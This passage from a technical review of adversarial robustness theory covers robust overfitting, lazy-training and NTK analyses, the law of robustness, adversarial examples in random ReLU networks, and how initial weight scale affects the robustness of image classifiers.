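| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

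The best figures are slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues used the test set to pick the best point in training, but most of the differences are too large for that to matter. Some of the gap that Schmidt and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10 probably came from training for too long.

The decline begins after the learning rate drops, so Rice and colleagues tried reducing it more gradually. The curves became smoother, but the networks still overfitted and their best robust accuracy was lower. Changing the network's size did not prevent the decline either.

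One explanation is that the network memorises random noise in individual training images. Li and Li (2023) showed that this happens gradually during adversarial training of a two-layer convolutional network. In Lee and Chung's later theory, it happens with images whose robust features the network cannot represent. Overfitting may be avoidable in principle. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) constructed large networks that fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and, under certain conditions on the data and the budget, are also robust on new inputs. But their construction does not show that gradient descent would find such a network, and they conclude that some gap between training and test robustness is inevitable.

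### A very wide network trained for too long

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, offer a different explanation, based on lazy training. With squared error, standard training of a network's linear approximation has an exact solution. After training time $t$, the output on an input $x$ is

$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\Theta(X,X)\,t}\big)\big(f_0(X)-Y\big),$$

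where $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and labels, $f_0$ is the function the network computes before training, and Θ is the neural tangent kernel. The exponential term is the part of the initial error that training has not yet removed.

Fu and Wang model an attack by letting the perturbation follow the gradient of the loss for a fixed search time $S$, with a learning rate $\eta$ that sets the attack's strength. The attack increases the network's error on a training input at a rate of $\eta K$ times the current error, where $K$ is the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to that input. An error that starts at $r$ therefore grows to $r\,e^{\eta KS}$ by the end of the search. Training then updates the weights using this larger error, so the network fits the input faster.

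In the formula, adversarial training replaces the time $t$ with a separate effective time for each training input, which is longer by the factor $e^{\eta KS}$. Suppose the factor is 2 for one image and 4 for another. After 10 units of training, the network has fitted them roughly as if standard training had run for 20 units on the first and 40 on the second. This change in effective time is the only difference between the two kinds of training, so if training continues for long enough, every effective time goes to infinity and the exponential term disappears. The network then ends at the same function as in standard training and loses whatever robustness it had gained.

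Fu and Wang tested whether the clocks matter by choosing them directly. They computed the infinitely wide version of a three-layer network from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and set the clocks to minimise the adversarial loss on 2,000 others. With a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 23.5%, compared with 2.8% for the infinitely wide network at the end of standard training and 26.9% for an adversarially trained network of ordinary width. Stopping the clocks at the right values can therefore make a network substantially more robust.

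It's less clear that ordinary networks lose their robustness in this way. The attack in the theory has no fixed budget, and at a constant η the perturbation shrinks in proportion to the error on the clean input. Once the network fits the clean data exactly, the attack does nothing, whereas PGD would still search the whole budget from a random start. The linear approximation also uses the untrained network's input gradients throughout, so training cannot reduce them, although that reduction is the main effect of adversarial training in the penalty view. Fu and Wang prove that the approximation is accurate over any fixed training time, but the result that robustness is lost concerns infinite training time and assumes small perturbations.

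The size of the decline varies in practice. Rice and colleagues' final CIFAR-10 network still had 48.6% robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, far above the few per cent of a standard network. On ImageNet with an ℓ2 attack, robust accuracy fell to 5.2%, much closer to a complete loss.

### The optimiser

Two networks that both withstand every attack on the training set can differ in robustness on new data because they were trained with different algorithms. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) compare methods that choose the step that most reduces the loss for a given step size, but measure that size in different norms. Gradient descent uses the ℓ2 norm. Coordinate descent uses the ℓ1 norm, so it changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step. For linear classifiers on robustly separable data, they prove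 that each method, with infinitely small steps, converges to the classifier with the smallest weights in that method's norm among those that keep all robust margins at 1 or more.

The best norm to minimise depends on the data. Suppose the true classifier uses only $k$ of the $d$ features and each input has only $k$ non-zero features. Tsilivis and colleagues bound the robust test error under an ℓ∞ attack. The part of the bound due to the attack is proportional to $\varepsilon k$ for the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm and to $\varepsilon\sqrt{kd}$ for the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm. With $k=4$ and $d=10{,}000$, these are 4ε and 200ε. If the true classifier uses all the features and only the inputs are sparse, the bounds favour the ℓ2 norm.

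In simulations where both were dense, the methods did about equally well in standard training. In adversarial training with few inputs, the gap between training and test robustness differed by more than 20 percentage points between methods, although the bounds had suggested little difference. This difference disappears as the budget approaches the largest value at which the data are still robustly separable, because all the methods then converge to the same classifier.

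The choice of optimiser also affects neural networks, but less predictably. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to distinguish the digits 2 and 7, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. Gradient descent and sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set. On test images, sign descent was better by an average of 4.11 percentage points over three runs, and it avoided robust overfitting. In convolutional networks, gradient descent did better. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting may occur when an optimiser's implicit bias takes effect late in training, but they leave this for future work.

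### The number of parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connect robustness with the size of the model. Suppose that the labels contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and that a model with $p$ parameters has a mean squared error of at most $\sigma^2-\kappa$ on $n$ training inputs. It must then have fitted some of the noise. With high probability, every such model satisfies

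$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. A model with about $n$ parameters may be able to fit the labels, but its Lipschitz constant is at least of order $\sqrt d$. To keep the constant from growing with $d$, it needs about $nd$ parameters.

The proof starts with a single function chosen before the data is drawn. Bubeck and Sellke assume isoperimetry, a property of Gaussian and many other high-dimensional distributions. Under this assumption, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ takes almost the same value on nearly all inputs. If the labels are randomly +1 or −1, the chance that the function fits all $n$ of them is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. Among $N$ functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most $N$ times as large. A model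 with $p$ bounded parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithms, so a fit is likely only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

The law concerns the steepest place anywhere in input space. A smaller network could be flat around its training inputs and steep elsewhere, which is the pattern Roth and colleagues observed after adversarial training. If new inputs fall in the steep regions, robustness will not carry over to them. But the law doesn't specify where those regions are, and a small Lipschitz constant alone doesn't guarantee accurate predictions.

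Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, though they call the comparison highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 images. If the images really vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, the law requires about 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million.

The law requires the parameters to be at most polynomially large in $n$ and $d$. Without a limit, a single very large number could encode a list of functions, one of which fits the data. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network of this kind with one adjustable parameter, which has to range up to $2^{1024}$ (about $10^{308}$) for inputs with only 10 features. The original conjecture covered two-layer networks with weights of any size. Bubeck and Sellke left that case open, and *A law of robustness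 for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies it. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law in other ways, including to models with several outputs.

In practice the limit on the weights restricts very little. It enters the bound through $\log(1+60WJ/\kappa)$, where $W$ is the diameter of the set of allowed weights and $J$ is the most the function can change per unit change in the weights. If $60WJ/\kappa$ is a million, making $W$ a thousand times larger while $J$ stays the same lowers the bound by only 18%. In deep networks $J$ also grows with the weights, so the bound weakens with depth unless the product of the layers' norms is limited.

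The limit applies to the weights throughout training, including the final ones, and every common random initialisation satisfies it easily. A smaller initial scale doesn't change $n$, $d$ or $p$, so it doesn't reduce the number of parameters needed.

### A guarantee that needs a start near zero

Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) prove in *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* that a linear model's adversarial loss on new data converges to the lowest possible value as the training set grows. They assume that the labels are a linear function of Gaussian inputs plus noise, and they train with squared error and an ℓ2 attack. They weaken the attack wherever the input gradient is small, which smooths the kink in the adversarial loss at zero weights. The number of training inputs must grow faster than the square of the number of features, which for CIFAR-10 images would be about 9.4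 million, ignoring logarithms and constants. The initial weights only have to be bounded relative to the typical size of the labels.

The same result holds for a two-layer network, but under a much stricter condition on the initial weights. Xing and colleagues train only the first layer and draw its weights with variance $1/(dh^{1+\delta})$, where $h$ is the number of hidden units and $\delta > 0$. With 10,000 hidden units and $\delta = 0.5$, these weights are a thousand times smaller than under the LeCun rule, which sets the variance to $1/d$. The sum of the squares of all the first-layer weights is about $h^{-\delta}$, so the whole layer starts closer to zero as the network gets wider. For ReLU networks, they require the weights to start at exactly zero.

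The proof needs this because it compares the network with a linear one that starts from zero. The influence of the initial weights can grow at every training step, so they must be small enough for it to remain negligible at the end. The ReLU case shows how the network becomes linear. The first step from zero moves units with positive output weights in some direction $u$, and units with negative output weights in the direction $-u$. If the two groups are balanced, as Xing and colleagues require, their combined output is proportional to

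$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-u\cdot x)=u\cdot x .$$

The theorem is therefore about a network that has learned a linear function, and the lowest loss it can reach is the same as for linear regression. Larger initial weights might work as well, since Xing and colleagues prove that initial weights shrinking toward zero are sufficient but not that they are necessary.

Even starting the weights at zero doesn't help when there are far more features than training inputs. Xing and colleagues prove that in this case the adversarial loss goes to zero on the training set, but on new data it approaches the loss of a model that always predicts zero. The training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, so very small weights can fit them all, and the attack has little effect when the weights are small. A new input is nearly perpendicular to all the training inputs too, so the model's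 prediction for it is close to zero. An ℓ1 penalty on the weights fixes this if the best robust weights are sparse. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 50.3% to 54.3%.

### Where the initial weights matter

Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every algorithm that learns from the $n$ training inputs alone, whatever its random initialisation. Starting from pretrained weights can avoid the bound, because those weights contain information from other data. Bubeck and Sellke's law still applies to pretrained networks, since it covers every set of weights within the limit, regardless of how training produced them.

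For linear classifiers, Tsilivis and colleagues' result holds from any starting point, but only in the limit of infinite training. They also show that gradient descent favours a small ℓ1 norm if each weight is written as a difference of two squares, $u_+^2-u_-^2$. In that case they prove convergence only to a KKT point, so the starting weights can still affect the result, as in the earlier two-layer example.

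In Fu and Wang's theory, the initial weights affect the final network even after infinite training. Their distribution determines the kernel Θ, and the particular draw determines $f_0$. Once the exponential term has vanished, what remains of the initial function is

$$f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X).$$

The random initialisation's contribution to the trained network's output is zero at every training input but generally not at new ones. Averaging over many random initialisations removes this contribution, but a single trained network keeps it, along with any sensitivity to small input changes that it brings.

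## How vulnerable is an untrained network, and how much of that survives training?

A network with random weights has adversarial examples even before training. Training can leave part of the initial function in place, along with part of its vulnerability. Most results on this question concern standard training, but they also matter for adversarial training, which starts from the same random weights and has to remove any weaknesses they bring. One result covers every network whose weights stay close enough to their initial values, regardless of the training algorithm.

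### Why one gradient step is enough

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study the function

$$f(x)=\frac{a_1\psi(w_1\cdot x)+\dots+a_k\psi(w_k\cdot x)}{\sqrt k},$$

where $k$ is the number of hidden units and $\psi$ is the activation. Each output weight $a_\ell$ is +1 or −1 at random, and each hidden weight is Gaussian with variance $1/d$ for an input with $d$ features. The input has length $\sqrt d$, so a typical feature has size 1. The sign of $f(x)$ is the predicted class.

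Take the ReLU as the activation. Each $w_\ell\cdot x$ is a Gaussian with variance 1, and its ReLU has a mean square of 1/2. Because the signs $a_\ell$ are random, products of different terms cancel on average, so $f(x)^2$ also averages 1/2. The output is therefore typically about 0.7 in size. The gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{\ell:\,w_\ell\cdot x>0}a_\ell w_\ell .$$

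About half of the units are switched on, and each $w_\ell$ has a length of about 1. The cross terms cancel again, so the squared length of the gradient is about 1/2 and its length is about 0.7. If $f$ were linear, moving $x$ a distance of $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ along the gradient, in the direction that shrinks the output, would bring the output to zero. That distance is about 1, and going slightly further flips the prediction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so its length on this scale is about 55, and the perturbation is less than 2% of the image's length.

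The argument works only if the network stays nearly linear over that distance. A move of length 1 in a typical direction changes each $w_\ell\cdot x$ by about $1/\sqrt d$, so a unit switches on or off only if its $w_\ell\cdot x$ was already that close to zero. For CIFAR-10 this is about 0.6% of the units, and the gradient hardly changes. Bubeck and colleagues' proof has to rule out a large change for all directions at once. For ReLU networks it requires a width somewhat larger than $d$ but below about $e^{d^{0.24}}$. They also show that the attack can use the direction $\sum_\ell a_\ell w_\ell$, which doesn't depend on the image. By the same arithmetic, a step in this direction has to be about 1.4 times as long as the gradient step.

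*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) had proved an earlier version for multi-step attacks on networks with far fewer hidden units than input features. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) extended the result to a broader class of activations.

Adding layers doesn't remove this vulnerability unless there are a great many. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves that for any fixed number of layers, the perturbation still shrinks relative to the input as $1/\sqrt d$, although the constants grow exponentially with depth. If the depth instead grows as a power of $d$, a random network may have no adversarial examples, but only because it gives almost every input nearly the same output.

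Scaling the initial weights up or down does not change how vulnerable an untrained ReLU network without biases is. It multiplies the output and the gradient by the same factor, so the distance to a flipped prediction stays the same.

Under an ℓ∞ attack, vulnerability grows with the size of the image. For an image with $d$ input values, each entry of the gradient is about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, and the attack adds up all $d$ of them, so a budget of ε changes the output by about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. Enlarging an image from 32 to 256 pixels a side makes that change eight times as large. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same scaling holds for nearly all feedforward ReLU networks with He initialisation, including convolutional ones. Initial weights that shrink faster with the number of inputs would remove the dependence on $d$, but the signal would then fade from layer to layer, so a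 deep network would not train.

### When training can replace the initial function

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, ask what remains of this sensitivity when data are unlimited. The inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and the network has to learn the quadratic function

$$f_\star(x)=x^\top Bx-\mathrm{tr}(B)$$

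for a fixed matrix $B$ with no negative eigenvalues. They measure sensitivity by the mean squared length of the input gradient and divide it by that of $f_\star$, so a score of 1 means that the network is as sensitive as the function it should learn. This is an average slope, and it approximates the effect of a small ℓ2 attack. There is no attack during training.

In a fully trained network, gradient descent changes all the hidden weights. With a quadratic activation and $m$ hidden units, it reaches the best approximation to $B$ that $m$ units can represent, whatever the random initial weights were. If $m$ is at least $d$, this approximation is $B$ itself, and no effect of the initial weights remains.

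A random-features model keeps the hidden weights at their initial values and trains only the output weights. What it can learn depends on how well the covariance Γ of the initial weights matches the target, which Dohmatob and Bietti measure by

$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(B\Gamma)}{\|B\|_F\,\|\Gamma\|_F},$$

where $\|B\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $B$. For a very wide network, the test error, as a fraction of the error from always predicting zero, is $1-\alpha^2$, and the sensitivity is $\alpha^2$.

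Lazy training also adjusts the hidden weights, but only through the network's linear approximation at the start. Suppose that $B$ has eigenvalue 1 in half of all directions and 0 in the others, and that the networks are very wide. The formulas then give:

| Model | Test error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts zero | 1 | 0 |
| Random features, initial weights equally spread over all directions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
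| Random features, initial covariance proportional to $B$ | 0 | 1 |
| Lazy training, ignoring the initial function | 0 | 1 |
| Full training | 0 | 1 |

The two scores add up to 1 in every row, which Dohmatob and Bietti interpret as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the mean squared gradient of a quadratic function with mean zero is always twice its mean squared output, so a network that has learned half of the target is also half as sensitive. The robustness score is more useful for comparing networks that are equally accurate.

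Full training doesn't always reduce sensitivity. With a quadratic activation, the untrained network's score is $(1+\|\Gamma\|_F^2)/\|B\|_F^2$. If the target is steep enough, this score is below 1, and learning the target makes the network more sensitive than it was at random initialization.

### What the initial function adds in lazy training

The table leaves out the function that a lazily trained network computes before training, although the linear approximation adds it to what the network learns. Dohmatob and Bietti state that including this function doesn't change the test error but adds all of the untrained network's sensitivity. In simulations with 450 input features, they report that robustness falls when the target is small compared with the initial weights.

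These two claims are hard to reconcile. A network at least as wide as the input with zero test error computes the target, so it must have the target's sensitivity. Lazy training can also remove the initial function completely. With fixed output weights $z_j$, the initial function is $\sum_j z_j(w_j\cdot x)^2$ and the learned part is $2\sum_j(a_j\cdot x)(w_j\cdot x)$, so setting $a_j=-z_jw_j/2$ cancels the initial function. A network that has not cancelled its initial function would have the extra sensitivity, but its test error would be higher too.

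Their analysis of training only the output weights, a simpler case, is consistent with this. Training to the end removes every effect of the initial output weights. Stopping early leaves some of the initial function, and both the test error and the sensitivity are then higher. A limited training set should have a similar effect, because in Fu and Wang's formula for lazy training, the initial function disappears at the training inputs but not at new ones.

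### Directions that the data never use

Gaussian inputs vary in every direction, so they expose every part of the initial function to training. Most of the variation in images lies in far fewer directions. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a dataset varies most, and 95% of the variance lies in 153 of 784 directions for MNIST and 216 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) gives these figures and studies the extreme case in which the data do not vary at all in $\ell$ of the $d$ directions.

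The network is $N(x)=\sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x)$ with $m$ hidden units. Training changes only the hidden weights $w_i$, and the output weights $u_i$ stay at $\pm1/\sqrt m$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w_i$ is a weighted sum of training inputs. If all of these inputs lie in a subspace, so does the gradient, and the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to that subspace, $\hat w_i$, stays at its random initial value however long training lasts.

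An attacker can use these leftover weights. At an input in the subspace, the part of the input gradient that points out of it is

$$\hat g=\sum_{i\ \text{active}}u_i\hat w_i .$$

With an initial variance of $1/d$, each $\hat w_i$ has a squared length of about $\ell/d$. If $k$ units are active, $\hat g$ has a length of about $\sqrt{k\ell/(md)}$, and Melamed and colleagues prove that it is almost certainly at least $1/\sqrt2$ times that length. If half of the units are active and the data use a tenth of the directions, the length is about 0.67. The whole gradient of an untrained network has a length of about 0.71, so standard training has removed almost none of the initial sensitivity in this example.

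A large gradient doesn't guarantee that a small perturbation flips the prediction, because units may switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues construct a perturbation that provably flips the prediction. It has the same direction for every input and lies entirely outside the data's subspace, so it brings the input no closer to any example of the other class. The proof requires ℓ to be at least $32(m-1)\ln(m^2d)$. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, that allows at most eight hidden units, even if the data leave nearly every direction unused. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a technical limitation. The result about the gradient has no such limit on width.

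The weakness comes directly from the initial weights, and Melamed and colleagues offer two ways to reduce it. One is to start with smaller weights. If their standard deviation is $\beta$, the length of $\hat g$ is almost certainly at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$. Reducing $\beta$ from $1/\sqrt d$ to $1/(d\sqrt2)$ lowers this bound to at most $1/\sqrt d$, so a perturbation outside the subspace would have to be roughly as large as the image itself. For CIFAR-10, the initial weights would be about 78 times smaller than usual.

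The other remedy is weight decay with an ℓ2 penalty. The loss has no influence on $\hat w_i$, so the penalty multiplies it by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the penalty. After $T$ steps, this has the same effect as starting with weights $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ times as large in these directions. The decay can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0005, a 78-fold reduction takes about 87,000 steps, or more than 220 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128.

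Smaller initial weights protect a network only against perturbations in directions the training data doesn't use. Melamed and colleagues trained a three-layer network on MNIST images reduced to a 32-dimensional subspace, and divided the first layer's initial weights by increasingly large factors. With smaller initial weights, flipping a prediction took a larger perturbation if the attack could leave the subspace, but about the same perturbation if it had to stay inside. Real images vary a little in the remaining directions too, so training changes the weights there, though only weakly.

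### How adversarial training closes these directions

Adversarial training changes the parts of the weights outside the data subspace, which standard training leaves fixed, because attacked inputs no longer lie in that subspace. In Melamed and colleagues' network, an ℓ2 attack on an input $x$ with label $y$ and input gradient $g$ adds $\delta=-y\varepsilon g/\|g\|$. The training step then changes the weights of each active unit by a positive multiple of $y\,u_i(x+\delta)$, where $u_i$ is the unit's output weight. The part of this change outside the subspace is a negative multiple of $u_i\hat g$, where $\hat g$ is the part of $g$ outside the subspace. Since $\hat g$ is the sum over active units of $u_i$ times the part of their weights outside the subspace, these changes shrink it.

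Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network of nearly the same design at each size. After standard training, the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient still grew with $\sqrt d$, as it does before training. Vulnerability grew along with the gradient, while clean accuracy stayed the same. PGD training reduced the dependence on image size and, at high enough strength, removed it, but clean accuracy began to fall at about that strength.

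Enlarging images by copying pixels confines them to a small subspace. At 256 pixels a side, each original pixel appears 64 times, so the subspace has only 1/64 of the dimensions of the full input space. Melamed and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover convolutional networks, but it would predict the $\sqrt d$ dependence that survives training. The dependence on image size was much the same when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues instead shrank 256-pixel ImageNet photographs.

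The improvement was smaller on new images. During training, the input gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and this gap also increased with $\sqrt d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to return to their initial gradients away from the training data. In the two-layer network this could happen because adversarial training shrinks the sum $\hat g$ for the units that are active on the training inputs. A new input activates a different set of units, whose leftover weights may not cancel.

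### Networks that stay close to their start

If training hardly moves the weights, the initial vulnerability survives under any training method. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks of the kind Bubeck and colleagues studied, with inputs of length 1 and initial weights of variance 1. The proof covers every network in which no unit's weight vector has moved further than $C_0/\sqrt m$ from its initial value, where $m$ is the width and $C_0$ is a constant. With high probability over the random initial weights, one gradient step of length about $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension, flips the prediction of every such network on a given input. For any distribution of inputs of length 1, their robust error is at least 90%.

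The proof repeats the derivation for random networks and shows that it still holds after small movements of the weights. Each of the $m$ units changes the output by at most $C_0/\sqrt m$ times $1/\sqrt m$, so the output changes by at most $C_0$ in total and stays of constant size. The gradient starts at a length of order $\sqrt d$. Movements this small switch only about $\sqrt m$ of the $m$ units on or off, so the gradient keeps a length of at least $\sqrt d/4$. The ratio of output to gradient length is therefore still of order $1/\sqrt d$.

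The theorem requires a width between $d^{2.4}$ and about $e^{d^{0.24}}$. Ignoring constants, no width satisfies both limits unless the input has at least about 3 million features, so the theorem does not directly apply to networks for CIFAR-10.

Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the effect also appears in networks of ordinary size. They used PGD adversarial training to teach networks to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, and after each step moved back any weights that had gone too far. With 1,000 hidden units and $C_0=10$, robust accuracy fell to zero once the perturbation was slightly longer than $5/\sqrt d$.

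They then fixed the perturbation at 0.2, a fifth of the image's length, and varied how far the weights could move. Robust accuracy was zero when this limit was well below about $25/\sqrt m$ and 100% when it was just above. With 1,000 units, $25/\sqrt m$ is 0.79, less than 3% of a weight vector's initial length of 28. On this easy task, the weights therefore had to leave the region the theorem covers for the network to become robust, but they didn't have to move far. The theorem holds $C_0$ constant while the gradient grows as $\sqrt d$. With 784 pixels, $\sqrt d$ is only 28, so a $C_0$ of 25 is already large enough for training to raise the output by much more than the attack can lower it.

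### Does this contradict the convergence proofs?

Proofs that adversarial training succeeds in very wide networks seem to contradict Wang and colleagues' theorem, because they also keep the weights near their initial values. One of these proofs, by Gao and colleagues, shows that adversarial training does nearly as well as the best weights near the initial ones. Wang and colleagues argue that no weights there are robust, so this guarantee would be empty. They add that Gao and colleagues bound only the error on training data, but this doesn't remove the conflict, because the 90% bound holds for any distribution, including one that picks at random from a fixed training set.

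At least for two-layer networks, Gao and colleagues' result does not conflict with Wang and colleagues', because the two apply to different widths. Gao and colleagues prove that robust weights exist near the initial weights, but their proof uses an exponential width, which is above Wang and colleagues' upper limit. The proof also does not cover the ReLU. For deeper networks, Gao and colleagues assume that such weights exist, and neither result shows whether they do.

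Zhang and colleagues' proof is a harder case because it covers two-layer ReLU networks of polynomial width. The difference there is the initial scale. Their output weights are $\pm m^{-1/3}$, so the hidden weight vectors must move by at least $m^{-2/3}$ on average to change the output by 1. Their hidden weights have variance $1/m$, while Wang and colleagues use variance 1. Multiplying the hidden weights by $\sqrt m$ to match turns the minimum distance into $m^{-1/6}$. For a million hidden units this is 0.1, but the limit in Wang and colleagues' vulnerability theorem is only $0.001\,C_0$. The network is still close to its start relative to the length of its weights, but it is far outside the region the theorem covers.

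Zhang and colleagues' scale also makes the untrained function very small. Its input gradient has a length of order $\sqrt d/m^{1/3}$, which goes to zero at the widths their theorem requires, so the network starts out almost flat. In Wang and colleagues' setting, the gradient's length is of order $\sqrt d$ at any width, so training has to overcome a steep random function while barely moving the weights.

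## Can the size of the initial weights predict final robustness?

Initial weights that remain after training can leave a network sensitive to small changes, so their size might predict how robust it will be. Zhu and colleagues bound the effect of random perturbations in terms of a network's width, depth and initialisation scheme. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues, 2024) bounds the effect of the worst perturbation in terms of the norm of the initial weights and the number of training epochs. Neither paper uses adversarial training.

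### Depth and the variance of the initial weights

Zhu and colleagues call their measure perturbation stability:

$$\mathscr P(f,\varepsilon)=\mathbb E_{x,\hat x,W}\,\big\|\nabla_x f(x)^\top(x-\hat x)\big\|_2 .$$

Here $\hat x$ is a random point within ℓ2 distance ε of the input $x$, and the average runs over inputs, perturbations and initial weights $W$. Despite the name, a larger value means a less stable network.

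Their main theorem covers lazily trained ReLU networks with $L$ layers, width $m$, $d$ inputs and $o$ outputs. Write $\beta_1$, $\beta$ and $\beta_L$ for the standard deviations of the initial weights in the first, hidden and output layers. Up to a constant,

$$\frac{\mathscr P(f,\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\;\lesssim\;\Big(\sqrt{L^3m^2\beta_1^2\beta_L^2}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{m\,o\,\beta_1^2\beta_L^2}\Big)\,\gamma^{L-2},\qquad \gamma=\beta\sqrt{m/2}.$$

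The first term limits how much training changes the input gradient, and the second describes the untrained network. The factor γ comes from the same calculation as He and colleagues' rule. On average, a hidden layer multiplies the squared length of a small perturbation by $\gamma^2 = m\beta^2/2$. γ is 1 under He initialisation and $\sqrt2/2$, or about 0.71, under LeCun initialisation.

| Scheme | Bound on $\mathscr P/\varepsilon$ | Depth factor $\gamma^{L-2}$ at $L=10$ |
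|---|---|---|
| LeCun | $\big(\sqrt{L^3m/d}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{o/d}\big)(\sqrt2/2)^{L-2}$ | 0.0625 |
| He | $\sqrt{L^3m/d}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{o/d}$ | 1 |
| NTK as in Zhu and colleagues | $\sqrt{L^3m/o}\;e^{-m/L^3}+1$ | 1 |

For a ten-layer MNIST network with He initialisation, increasing the width from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces the first term from about 13 to 0.005, while the second stays at 0.11. Zhu and colleagues conclude that extra width first harms robustness and then helps it. Extra depth harms robustness under the He and NTK schemes but helps under LeCun's.

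They tested this on MNIST with fully connected networks of 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384. Perturbation stability rose with depth under He initialisation and fell under LeCun initialisation. At every depth, it rose and then fell as width increased. Convolutional networks showed larger differences between depths, and width had only a slight effect in residual networks.

The formula matches the experiments only roughly. It peaks at a width of $L^3/2$, which is 500 units for ten layers and 4 for two. The narrowest network tested had 16 units, so the two-layer curve should have fallen from the start, but it rose first. The formula leaves out constants, which could explain the mismatch.

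The exponential factor also depends on a doubtful step in the proof. Zhu and colleagues bound the probability that the trained network's input gradient differs from the initial one by more than δ, and then integrate over all δ from zero upwards. But they derive the bound only for δ above about $m\beta_1\beta_L\gamma^{L-2}$. Below that threshold, the probability could be as high as 1, which adds a term of order $\sqrt{m/d}$ under He initialisation that keeps growing with width. A better argument might repair the proof, but for now the case for very wide networks depends mainly on the experiments.

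### Smaller outputs are not safer predictions

Perturbation stability measures how much the output changes, but not relative to the output's size. In a ten-layer ReLU network without biases, LeCun weights are He weights divided by $\sqrt2$ in every layer, so with the same random draw, every output and every gradient is 1/32 as large. The LeCun network scores 32 times better, even though the same perturbations fool both untrained networks. Its better score reflects the fading signal that He and colleagues designed their rule to prevent.

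Training has to reverse this fading. In a ReLU network without biases, $f(x)=\nabla f(x)\cdot x$, so for inputs of length 1 the gradient's length is at least $|f(x)|$. A network that has learned to output 1 must therefore have a gradient of length 1 or more, whatever its depth and initialisation. The LeCun bound shrinks towards zero as layers are added, so for deep enough networks it can apply only to a network that has not yet fitted its labels. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks are hard to train from LeCun weights, and they recommend balancing robustness against ease of training.

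Averaging over random perturbations is a smaller problem. For a nearly linear network with one output and 784 inputs, the worst perturbation of a given length changes the output about 35 times as much as a random one on average. That ratio is the same for every such network, so both measures rank networks in the same order. With ten outputs, the ratio can range from about 9 to 35, depending on the lengths and directions of the outputs' gradients. But neither measure shows whether the loss curves within the perturbation budget or how many predictions change.

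### Very small initial weights

Zhu and colleagues also study two-layer networks that start with weights far below the usual size and leave the lazy regime. If the standard deviation is $m^{-c}$ with $c\ge1.5$, and there are $n$ training inputs with $m$ much larger than $n^2$, they prove that early in training

$$\frac{\mathscr P(f,\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\;\lesssim\;\frac{\sqrt{n\log m}+n}{m^{c-1}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n^3m}}+\frac{1}{m^{c-0.5}}\right).$$

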